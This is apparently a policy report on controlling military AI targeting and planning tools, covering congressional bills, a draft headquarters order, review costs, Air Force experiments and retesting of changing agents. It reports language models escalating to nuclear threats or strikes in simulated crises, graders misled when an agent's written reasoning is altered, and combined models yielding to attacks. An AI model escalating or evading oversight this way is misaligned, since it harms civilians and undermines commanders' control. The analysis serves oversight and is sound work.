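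The House version (H.R. 8800) is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but its wording covers decision support more clearly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the House markup, which would have the department write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The text lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and recommending engagements. That would cover A, B, C and planning software such as Thunderforge. The provision appears to be section 1513, "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", in the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text. Its weakness is that the department would decide what the guidelines require. A final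 act that combined the House's coverage with the Senate's duties would be stronger than either version.

The House and Senate have not agreed on a text. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate vote was 50 to 46, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), which also describes committee staff negotiating a compromise in November, after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from 3 January 2027.

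On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a vote on a package that may include the act. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, quotes him as saying that the text had to be out that weekend for Congress to act before government funding runs out on 11 December. Some Democrats still want a clause cutting off money for the war. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, also expected the final text within days, and says the administration usually lobbies for last changes at this stage. The final text was not public as of 5 December, so nobody outside the negotiations could say which AI provisions were in it.

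If the act fails, the House and Senate versions and the six separate bills all expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so his and Coons's wording, including its exemptions, would be a likely starting point for the next attempt.

### A draft for one headquarters

A commander can restrict a tool without waiting for Congress. Suppose the river headquarters starts with this rule: "Agentic tools may not select targets without human approval." The rule doesn't cover A, which is not agentic, and the other three suppliers will each argue that their tool already complies. B's supplier will argue that B only suggests targets, C's that moving a drone is not selecting a target, and D's that three minutes of silence counts as approval.

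A second draft names actions instead of types of tool:

1. No program may send a target or a fire order to a firing unit until an officer has approved that target. Silence is not approval.
2. No program may move a sensor, change the shared target list or task another unit unless an officer has approved the action, or the commander has authorised that kind of action in writing with limits on time and equipment.
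3. Before approving a target that software proposed, an officer must check it against current evidence that the software neither produced nor selected.
4. The headquarters must record what the software searched, what it left unopened, what the officer consulted and what the officer decided.
5. Only the commander may waive clause 3, in writing, for a named operation and for no more than 72 hours. Nobody may waive clause 1, which does not apply to the interception of incoming munitions.
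6. This order expires after a year unless the commander renews it.

Clause 1 forbids D. Clause 2 allows C to move a drone only within limits that the commander has set. It also applies to the earlier case in which B wrote to the target list and an old rule sent a drone after each entry. The word "program" covers both the rule and the agent, so nobody has to prove that either is agentic. Clauses 3 and 4 apply to B.

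The draft still doesn't cover A. If A lists three bridging vehicles when the database records one, and the analyst nominates the other two, the software has not "proposed" either target. Clause 3 would work better if it covered any target that "relies on text, labels or scores that a model generated". That wording covers A, B and the image classifier, but not the map, the fuel table or an ordinary database query. "Relies on software" would be too broad, because every nomination relies on a map display, and officers would either check everything or ignore the clause.

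Clause 3 also prevents the headquarters from approving more of these targets than its reviewers can fully check. For the team of four, that is 16 an hour, however many B proposes. The commander may not notice this limit when signing the order.

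## Weigh the operational cost of a restriction

Clause 3 of the draft order limits the river headquarters to 16 fully checked targets an hour, although configuration B can propose 80. Before the order goes out, the staff should estimate how much the commander gives up by signing it. The loss depends on what the tool contributes, which is harder to establish than officials' statements suggest, and on whether the headquarters could have used the extra targets.

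### How a rule becomes too broad

Suppose the commander had signed a shorter order instead: "No AI tool may act until an officer has approved." It would stop D from firing, which is its purpose. It would also affect several tools that nobody was worried about:

- The supply office's software forecasts demand and orders fuel overnight. Under the order, a routine delivery waits until a supply officer wakes up, and a depot may run dry in the meantime.
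- Translation software turns intercepted radio traffic into English as it arrives. An officer who cannot read the original would have to approve each message before analysts saw it, which adds a delay and checks nothing.
- Missile-warning software compares radar tracks and alerts the batteries. A short-range ballistic missile arrives within minutes, so an approval step could use up most of the warning.
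- A cyber defence program disconnects infected computers from the network. An intruder can spread to other machines while the duty officer reads the request.

For most of these tools, a mistake usually does less harm than a delay. A false missile warning sends crews to shelter unnecessarily, and an administrator can reconnect a computer that was wrongly disconnected. The tools still need some limits, because crews who hear ten false alarms a day will ignore later warnings. But those limits should concern accuracy, which officer approval does little to improve.

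A rule can also cover the right tool but require approval at the wrong point. An agent like B may run thirty searches to answer one question. If an analyst needs a minute to approve each search, the list arrives half an hour later and is no more reliable, because a search usually looks reasonable until somebody sees what it missed. By the twentieth search, most people would be pressing "yes" without reading. An analyst who instead reads the log of all thirty searches once, at the end, gets better protection with less effort.

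Vague wording does damage that is harder to see. Clause 2 of the draft order forbids a program to "task another unit" without approval. A missile warning that tells crews to take cover arguably tasks them, so a cautious duty officer might switch the warnings off until a lawyer decides whether the clause applies. Directive 3000.09 has been misread in a similar way, and people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believe it bans autonomous weapons.

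It is hard to say how often units give up lawful tools for this reason, because there is no record of a tool that nobody opened, and low usage alone is weak evidence of it. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, put the share of the Pentagon's workforce using AI at work in 2025 below 2%, or fewer than 50,000 of 3 million people. A year later Maven alone had more than 100,000 users, though the public text of the directive had not changed, so rules were probably not the main obstacle. Some reluctance also comes from distrust of the tools. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier Pentagon research test who switched off a fighter jet's AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

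### What the Air Force experiments measured

The best public figures on speed come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that began in 2025. Software teams build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, and the organisers compare the results with those of crews working unaided. In May 2026, a larger version called MASH linked several tools together.

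| Experiment | Task | Crews alone | With AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Battle management decisions | No figure | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, 2025 | Choose a weapon for an identified target | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accounts differ |
| DASH-3, 2025 | Plan courses of action across air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool | As shown |
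| MASH, 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons, plan courses of action | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in that time, according to one captain | Analysis unfinished |

Air Force accounts of DASH-2 differ somewhat on how well the software performed. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, written for the wing that hosted the experiment, describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, told reporters that some of the software's plans would not work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him describing subtle errors, and The War Zone gives his example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day. He attributed the problems partly to the two weeks developers had to build the tools.

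Subtle errors are harder to manage when a tool produces many options. According to Henley, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. The release also describes an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, a rate that one adjustment would have raised above 90%. If a tool with a 70% rate offered 300 options, 90 would be invalid, and a planner who needs one sound plan would still have to find it. The eight seconds cover writing the options but not checking them.

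The DASH-3 results are the most striking because the AI's plans were better as well as faster. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the figures, 97% for the AI and 48% for the human crews. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explains their limits. The crews mostly knew air operations and had an hour to solve problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One member was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people under pressure forgot or misremembered, and the data were unclassified approximations of what crews normally use. The crews' 48% therefore does not show how an experienced staff performs at its own job.

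The winning tool also had help from its developers, who had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts of the briefing so that the software could use them. The "under a minute" figure excludes that work. The comparison uses the best tool but typical human performance, so it would favour the machines even if the average tool were no better than the crews. The organisers announced weather delays and airfield closures by hand, although weather had caused the software trouble in DASH-2. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts), but that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

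Generating courses of action faster also shortens only part of the planning process. The Air Force's framework treats it as one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute. If every step took 19 minutes, the process would take about four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save 7% of it. MASH tried to go further by joining three tools from different developers, but linking tools also compounds their errors. If each were right nine times in ten and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

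The speed claim from MASH is weaker than the DASH figures. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying his team managed five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one a week earlier. The team presumably also learned during that week, which could explain part of the gain. Another DASH event took place before September 2026, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives only officials' remarks about workload, with no speed or quality results.

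The experiments are good evidence that software can draft options far faster than a crew can, but the evidence that its options are better comes mainly from one tool in one experiment. Even if a restriction had added ten minutes of review to a machine-written plan, most crews in DASH-2 and DASH-3 would still have saved time by using the software, provided they reviewed one or two plans rather than all 300.

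### Maven's effect on staffing and tempo

The most quoted figure for Maven comes from Probasco's history of the platform, which reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco drew on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. The corps was practising, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. The study set out to explain how the Army built the system, and it does not define "performance". Better satellites and networks would also have reduced the staff needed since 2003, even without AI. The saving is probably large, but 100 to 1 is a rough comparison and should not be treated as a measurement in a cost estimate.

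CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it is quoting Probasco's study, so the two count as one piece of evidence. CSIS also reports a tenfold increase in the number of targets American forces could strike in a day. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an anonymous official credits language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it measures neither. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, but that figure measures tempo, and the strikes that day included the one on the school in Minab.

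Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work and did nothing else, they could spend 72 seconds on each decision. Checking each decision for 15 minutes would take 250 reviewers. Nobody has reported reaching 1,000 decisions an hour, so a rule that prevents units from doing so would limit a future goal without removing a capability they already have.

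Maven's least disputed benefit is that it collects and sorts information. Drew Cukor, who founded the Pentagon's Maven project, said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time getting the data and 3% analysing it, or about 22 minutes of a 12-hour shift. CSIS also cites the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If a headquarters forbids software from labelling images, most will go unseen, because it could not realistically employ enough analysts to look at them all. Restrictions should therefore be light on gathering and sorting, which should be logged, and heavier on what enters a target nomination.

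Commanders make broader claims. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, says the tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports a similar claim about the Iran campaign from Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command. Both may be right, and a commander's experience counts for something. But checking Cooper's claim requires a count of decisions that turned out badly, and checking Conley's requires an estimate of how many aircraft would otherwise have been lost. Officials should ask for those figures when someone uses such a claim to argue against a restriction.

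### When faster advice is worse advice

Abandoning a quickly written plan can take longer than writing it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, in which one team used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan ignored resource limits but looked sound, and the team built on it. Half an hour into play they realised it could not work, yet one member still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

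Crews in DASH-3 needed about 19 minutes to write a plan unaided, so a tool that saves those 19 minutes but then misleads a team for 30 minutes has slowed the team down. DASH-3 judges rated each plan on its own as viable or not. The War College game also showed how a bad plan affects the people who receive it, which is closer to what a commander needs to know.

Wilcox and Metcalf's other exercise, on 1 July 2025, asked Army strategists in training to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students settled on a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. They never considered Taiwan, and Donovan's output did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models by their nature cannot reason about situations without precedent. One exercise can't support so general a claim, particularly since the students also overlooked Taiwan and the scenario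 did not mention it. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. The anchoring in the July game is a more useful finding because it concerns human behavior, which a better model would not necessarily change. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Simulated crises raise the concern that a model may propose options that are too aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in seven nuclear crisis scenarios. Some had no deadline and others ended after 12 to 20 turns. The models chose among 30 moves, each scored by its level of escalation. Proposing a ceasefire scored -15, returning to the starting positions scored 0, and announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" scored 125. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450,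 and a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres scored 1,000.

The study's headline figure is 95% of games, but accounts differ on what happened in them. King's College London, in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), says the models threatened nuclear strikes. Tom's Hardware, in *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, reports that at least one tactical weapon was detonated in 20 of the 21 games, and that models launched strategic strikes three times. A warning and a detonation are more than 300 points apart on Payne's own ladder. Anyone who cites the figure to support a restriction should say whether they mean threats or detonations.

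Either version is worrying, but neither shows how a staff tool would perform, because the models chose the moves themselves, whereas a planning tool drafts options for an officer who can refuse them. Developers have since released successors to all three models. It also matters how often people would have chosen the same moves in the same seven scenarios. Futurism links Payne's result to an experiment about two years earlier in which all five models were willing to recommend nuclear weapons, so the tendency has appeared in at least two generations of models. Researchers are still widening the tests, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), from August, covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

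A rule about target nomination would not have applied to the War College plan or the simulated crises, because neither involved a target list. A headquarters could restrict the planning step by requiring planners to write down their own options, including at least one that lowers tension, before they open the tool. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend much the same order, in which people think first and then use the machine to find what they missed. The requirement would add perhaps 20 minutes and would not ban any tool.

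### What a mandatory check would cost at the river

The numbers in this example are invented, as in the earlier example about the headquarters' reviewers. B still nominates 80 targets an hour, 72 correct and eight wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct one. A three-minute look still catches a quarter of the errors. A 15-minute check now catches three quarters of them instead of all, because the raw video may be blurred and the nearest unit may not answer the telephone.

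| Rule and staffing | Correct targets approved per hour | Wrong targets approved per hour | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: four reviewers look at all 80 for three minutes each | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Mandatory 15-minute check, four reviewers | 14.4 | 0.4 | 2.7% |
| Mandatory 15-minute check, 20 reviewers | 72 | 2 | 2.7% |

Four reviewers can check 16 nominations an hour. On average, 14.4 of those are correct and 1.6 are wrong. The reviewers miss a quarter of the wrong ones, so they approve 0.4 wrong targets an hour. Compared with having no rule, the headquarters approves 5.6 fewer wrong targets and 57.6 fewer correct ones an hour, or about ten correct targets given up for each mistake avoided. With 20 reviewers, it gives up no correct targets and avoids four mistakes an hour, but needs 16 more people on every shift.

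Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends mostly on how many targets the headquarters can attack, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the artillery has the guns and shells to attack 12 an hour. Even with the rule, four reviewers approve more targets than that. If the commander picks 12 from the approved list without knowing which are wrong, they will include about 0.9 mistakes on average without the rule and 0.3 with it. In this case, the rule takes the reviewers some extra effort but doesn't reduce the number of targets attacked.

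If aircraft and rockets could attack all 80, and the enemy brigade would be across the river in an hour, the rule would leave about 58 real targets untouched when they matter. Delay adds to the loss. Bridging vehicles parked in a wood may still be there at noon, but the queue would hold 192 nominations after three hours, and any vehicle that drives off before its nomination is checked is lost as a target. In a fast-moving operation, holding a nomination usually means losing the target. Officers can reduce the loss by checking the most valuable targets first, which the table does not account for.

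The catch rate is the other assumption that can reverse the answer. If the 15-minute check caught only a quarter of the errors, as a quick look does, 20 reviewers would approve 72 correct targets and six wrong ones an hour, the same result as without the rule but with five times the staff. A headquarters that hasn't measured its catch rate with planted errors can't tell whether the rule helps or whether a complaint about it is justified.

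Sixteen extra reviewers on each of three shifts is 48 people. That is few compared with the staff savings officials claim for Maven, which they say lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. If the actual savings are much smaller, the argument that a restriction would sacrifice enormous gains is also weaker.

### The argument over the Gillibrand bill

Public debate over Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill has focused more on whether it restricts too little than too much. Her office announced in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) that the bill "would prohibit" giving AI a part in choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons, using it to spy on people within the United States on a large scale, and building fully autonomous weapons for attack. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who has written a book on automated warfare, objected to that description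 in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. He calls it "misleading" to suggest that the bill will prohibit the military's use of AI, because an under secretary could approve high-consequence applications such as support for lethal targeting.

His example of such an under secretary was Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, a former Uber executive and a strong advocate of military AI. Michael is involved in this dispute as the official who might do the drafting. He does not appear to have publicly objected to the bill.

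Both descriptions are partly right. The bill forbids the uses that the senator's office named, with some exceptions, but González is correct about targeting support, for which the bill requires only approval. Of the four configurations at the river headquarters, "prohibit" fits only D.

Other specialists disagreed about the value of the safeguards. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considers the bill ambitious and its exceptions very strict, but concedes that the department will always find a way around Congress if it is determined to. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict prefers a vote in Congress to a waiver when people could die with little human intervention. González also asked what penalty would follow a violation. Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics said in Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) that much of the bill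 puts long-standing norms in writing.

If Wasser is right, the restriction would hamper operations mainly by delaying first use. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category, and an authorisation lasts three years, so the notice takes up 1.4% of the authorised period. The written approval, testing and legal review would take longer, but the department would complete them once, not for every target. Fifteen days can matter a lot in the first month of a war, but the bill allows later notice in an emergency.

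The phrase "intelligence support to lethal targeting" poses the more serious risk of being read too broadly. An official could read it as covering the translation software, since analysts use the software's output to find targets. The administration has made a general argument against such rules. In an executive order signed in June, President Trump called for AI to be "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats" and rejected "overly burdensome regulation". Unlike that argument, the translation example identifies a specific clause that would be a burden, which a drafter can fix.

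### Counting delay as a risk

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone equipment treats slow approval as a danger in its own right. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of its instructions to the offices that review these systems, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Under those instructions, every approval hurdle must have an owner, a deadline and a route for taking disputes higher. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an approving office has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office.

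The memo also bars a service from redoing a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and it requires offices to accept test results from elsewhere in the government. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork is completed. The department says these measures do not change the rules on when operators may use the equipment.

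Someone drafting rules for a tool like B could borrow much of this. A named owner and a deadline would help the supply officer whose fuel software is waiting for a signature, and the officer could contest a written refusal. A time-limited approval also suits software that changes every few months.

The reasoning applies less well to target nomination because the harms fall on different people. If an approval for counter-drone equipment is late, a drone may hit the base that asked for it, so the people weighing the risk are also exposed to it. A late check on a nomination usually loses the headquarters an opportunity, but omitting the check may kill somebody who had no say in the decision. The reciprocity rule is also risky for agents, because a test of B at another headquarters with different databases and permissions covers a different configuration, even though the product is the same.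 An update that lets B write to the shared target list should count as a material change, but a reviewer told to hurry may not look for it.

The requirement to sign refusals also encourages approval, because as summarised it does not require an equally detailed explanation for saying yes. An official who is unsure can approve the tool to avoid writing the explanation. A rule for targeting tools should require a few signed lines in both cases, covering what could go wrong if the tool is used and if it is not. The river commander would have to write that the brigade may cross before the checks are finished, and that one nomination in ten is wrong.

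### Narrower remedies

Exempting tools by function solves most of the problems caused by the one-sentence order. Fuel forecasts, missile warnings and the isolation of infected computers can operate without individual approval, within limits on accuracy or quantity. The exemption has to depend on what staff do with the output, because the same tool can serve different functions during a day. A machine translation poses little risk when it helps an analyst choose which intercept to read, but it becomes evidence when a target nomination rests on a place name in it. The wording suggested earlier for clause 3 would then require a full check, because it covers any target that relies on model-generated text. For the translation itself, it would be enough for a linguist to read the original sentence before anyone relies on the translation. This takes a few minutes and would catch a mistranslated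 place name.

Thresholds based on consequence save more staff time but are harder to write. Suppose 16 of the 80 nominations each hour are near houses, and reviewers check those for 15 minutes each and the other 64 for three. The work takes 432 minutes, so the headquarters needs eight reviewers instead of 20. It still approves all 72 correct targets, along with 5.2 wrong ones. Of the wrong ones, 0.4 are near houses, compared with 1.2 without the rule. The other 4.8 are in open country, where a strike could still kill a farmer driving a trailer or friendly troops in a misidentified vehicle.

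The threshold also relies on data that may be wrong. American records listed the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a rule that required full checks only for sites recorded as civilian would have given the school only the quicker checks. A threshold should use a criterion that does not depend on the targeting database, such as whether a recent image shows any building.

Emergency waivers are for when the brigade is about to cross and the checks would leave 58 targets untouched. The longer a waiver lasts, the more wrong approvals it adds. The draft order allows the commander to waive clause 3 for up to 72 hours. If B kept nominating 80 targets an hour, a 72-hour waiver would add about 4,150 correct approvals and about 400 wrong ones. A six-hour waiver, long enough for many river crossings, would add about 350 correct approvals and 34 wrong ones. Real nominations would not arrive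 at that pace for three days, but the ratio between the two waivers would be the same. The commander should probably shorten the limit to six hours and renew the waiver in writing if the fighting goes on, because somebody would then have to look at the tally.

Expiry dates help remove restrictions that are no longer needed. A check that made sense when B was wrong one time in ten may not be worth 15 minutes if tests show that a later version is wrong one time in 200. At 80 nominations an hour, the later version would nominate 0.4 wrong targets an hour before any review, the same number that four reviewers approve with the mandatory check in force. As with the bills, whether the order lapses should depend on measured error and catch rates as well as the date.

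The river headquarters could easily combine these remedies. The commander would exempt warnings, fuel orders and cyber defence by name, keep the full check for anything near a building or friendly troops, and cut the waiver to six hours. Reviewers would give the other nominations a quick look, and the log would record which check each nomination received. If the log later shows that most errors were in open country, the commander will know which part of the order to tighten.

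## Test the tool and classify it again when it changes

The commander's order and the file entry it is based on describe configuration B as it was when they were signed. Six months later, B may keep notes between shifts, search two more databases and give part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. These changes can happen without a new purchase, because an administrator switches on a feature, the supplier sends an update, or B keeps storing what it reads. The entry "chooses its own steps, no outside effects, high consequence" might still be accurate, but the test results in the file would no longer describe the tool the headquarters is using.

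### What testers assume

Officials have promised rigorous testing for Agent Network and similar projects. Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods are adequate for this. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They identified eight assumptions in four groups, and argue that agentic properties weaken all of them. The last column below applies each assumption to B.

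| Group | What testers assume | How B can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so a sample can represent the rest | Two similar requests lead B through different databases |
| | Testers know what the tool will read | B chooses its sources during the task |
| | The connected tools and databases stay as certified | An administrator connects another database |
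| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one process | Stored notes carry over from one trial to the next |
| | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | B's notes alter its answers while the version number stays the same |
| | The objective stays fixed | B reorders its priorities as reports arrive |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole as it did alone | A sub-agent now reads another agent's prose, which no tester wrote |
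| Supervisability | A person can follow the tool and step in in time | B produces 80 nominations an hour |

A decision to field a tool rests on a claim, some evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. If B found 94 of 100 planted vehicles in March, a commander who relies on it in June is arguing that it would do about as well with June's databases and notes. Richard and colleagues think the case for an agent usually fails at this argument. The March results can be accurate and satisfy every procedural requirement without being a good guide to how B performs in June.

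They inferred most of these weaknesses from how the methods and agents work, and did not test an agent themselves. They also read only public documents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

### Two examples from command posts

One of their scenarios returns to the agent that maintains a shared picture for a group of warships. When the watch changes, the relieving officer inherits the picture and the notes in which the agent stored its conclusions, with no distinction between what a sensor reported and what the agent inferred. If the agent decided at two in the morning that a slow contact was a fishing boat, the officer who arrives at six sees a fishing boat. The software has not changed, so no rule requires anyone to test it again. Wiping the notes at each change of watch would restore the version that testers approved, but it would defeat the purpose of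 the tool. It would be better to label each note with its source and time when the agent writes it, which Richard and colleagues say developers seldom do.

In another scenario, a planning agent divides a campaign problem among three sub-agents that work on supply, strikes and reconnaissance. The supply plan might depend on a brigade staying where it is until Thursday, while the strike plan has it moving on Tuesday. Each sub-agent would pass its own test, because the contradiction exists only in the combined plan. In an ordinary staff, the supply and operations officers would probably have found it by talking to each other, but the planning agent has replaced that conversation.

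Testers therefore have to examine the whole group after anyone adds an agent to it. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two AI models that each gave unsafe outputs in response to less than 3% of attacks. An attacker who combined the two succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment tested deliberate attacks rather than a command system, so the figures do not transfer, but they show that combining two safe models can produce an unsafe system.

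### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "B is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims, which depend on methods that are still maturing. Four of the ten concern groups of agents, such as being able to trace an error to the agent that made it. The others apply to B as it stands:

- Testers can trust the tool for a stated role in a stated context. Makers of self-driving cars do this by declaring the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance because the enemy is trying to leave the description behind.
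- They can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right.
- A program checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they happen.
- Testers know how much the tool varies from run to run, so they can tell a real change in behaviour from noise. They can then find the cause, and a correction reaches every part of the tool that relied on the mistake.

The claim about written rules is the easiest to support, because a program can block an action without anyone understanding the model. Judging sequences of steps is harder. A person can read only so many logs, so another AI model usually grades them instead. Richard and colleagues report that these graders change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions, and that altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false positives by up to 90%. The researchers recommend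 using graders to sort logs, not to certify tools.

They mostly don't cover supervisability, since evidence for it has to come from studies of operators. The river headquarters would have to rely on its own approval log and on errors it plants in the queue.

### Six steps for one headquarters

Richard and colleagues treat fielding an agent as a continuing decision. They argue that the uncertainty that testing cannot remove needs an expiry condition and someone responsible for it. A headquarters could apply this as follows.

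1. Record the configuration. Update the description in the tool's file and save a copy of the tool with its stored notes, because two installations of the same version with different notes can behave differently. Keep the whole copy frozen, so that an administrator can give it a sample of real requests each week and compare its answers with those of the tool in use.

2. State the claim. Name the role and the limits, and include a number that a test could contradict. "B is accurate" is useless. "Asked for bridging vehicles near the river, B fails to open a sighting from the last six hours in fewer than one request in 100" is testable.

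3. Test whole sequences of steps. Run the same request repeatedly from the same starting point and examine every search as well as the final list. Supporting the claim in step 2 takes about 300 runs without a failure, because a tool that failed once in 100 would get through 300 clean runs only about 5% of the time. Then repeat some of the runs with a month's notes loaded, and with false reports planted in the databases.

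4. Set an expiry date. Ninety days would suit a tool whose supplier updates it every few months, but no research supports a particular interval. When the date passes, the software should fall back to the last configuration with valid results. Otherwise an overdue test costs nobody anything.

5. Name an owner. This officer can withdraw the tool's permissions and signs the file over to a successor on leaving. The need is real. Some officials in the audit of Pentagon AI projects could not say whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, although six of the ten told the auditors that their teams had identified risks in operational use, as KJZZ reported.

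6. List the changes that reopen the file, and what each one reopens.

| Change | What to do again |
|---|---|
| New tool or wider permission | Classify the outside effects, then test sequences that use the new power |
| New database or sensor feed | Test, and check whether reviewers still have evidence of their own |
| Memory switched on or kept for longer | Update the list of agentic properties and test with notes loaded |
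| New model, new instructions or retraining | Repeat all the tests, even if the entry stays the same |
| New sub-agent, or another program that starts from the tool's output | Classify and test the combination as one tool |
| New use, such as targeting instead of supply | Rate the consequences again and find out who must now approve it |
| Behaviour outside the tested range | Suspend the permission involved, then test |

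An administrator can find most of these changes in the settings. A new use of the tool does not appear there, so the owner has to ask the analysts what they do with the output.

The list could also be too broad and slow a headquarters down for no benefit. American medical regulators let a manufacturer agree with them in advance on a limited range of changes that need no new approval, and Richard and colleagues suggest adopting this approach. At the river, the owner might agree in advance that connecting one more feed of the same sighting reports requires 50 test runs instead of the full set.

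### Configuration B gains a drone

Analysts at the river headquarters often find that B's best lead is a blurred image several hours old. They ask for a function that lets B send a surveillance drone for a closer look, which an administrator can add in a few minutes. B's entry then changes from "no outside effects" to "moves drones". B still differs from configuration C because it waits for a request and doesn't interrupt anyone. Under clause 2 of the draft order, the commander has to authorise the new power in writing, and sets the limits suggested earlier for C (untasked drones only, for at most 15 minutes).

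The limit on which drones B may use is fairly easy to test because the surrounding program compares each request with the tasking table and refuses any drone that has a job. Testers can try a few dozen awkward cases, such as a drone that received its task a second earlier, and the results remain valid when the model or its notes change. But the results depend on the table being up to date. If a company commander has borrowed a drone by radio and nobody has logged it, the program will treat the drone as free.

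Testers should repeat the 300 runs with simulated flights to check whether B uses the drone sensibly. They should look for flights that never change the list and for repeated visits to the same wood, which would show the enemy where the headquarters is looking.

The new function also undermines the human check, which a test of B alone would not reveal. Until now, reviewers verified B's nominations against raw drone video. Once B directs a drone, it selects what the video shows. The video may show three vehicles under the trees but not a road where B didn't send the drone. Clause 3 rules out that video as a check, so reviewers need a drone that an officer sent, a recent satellite image or a report from a patrol. If each check then takes 20 minutes instead of 15, the four reviewers can check 12 targets an hour instead of 16, which the commander should know before signing.

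A permission this new should expire quickly, perhaps after 30 days. If nobody has repeated the tests by then, B can no longer use the drone but keeps its other permissions.

### Army Cyber Command delegates in steps

The US Army already runs a programme that gradually extends AI agents' authority. Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks networks, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build the agents. About ten people develop and train them, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that by August the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the Pentagon's network every day.

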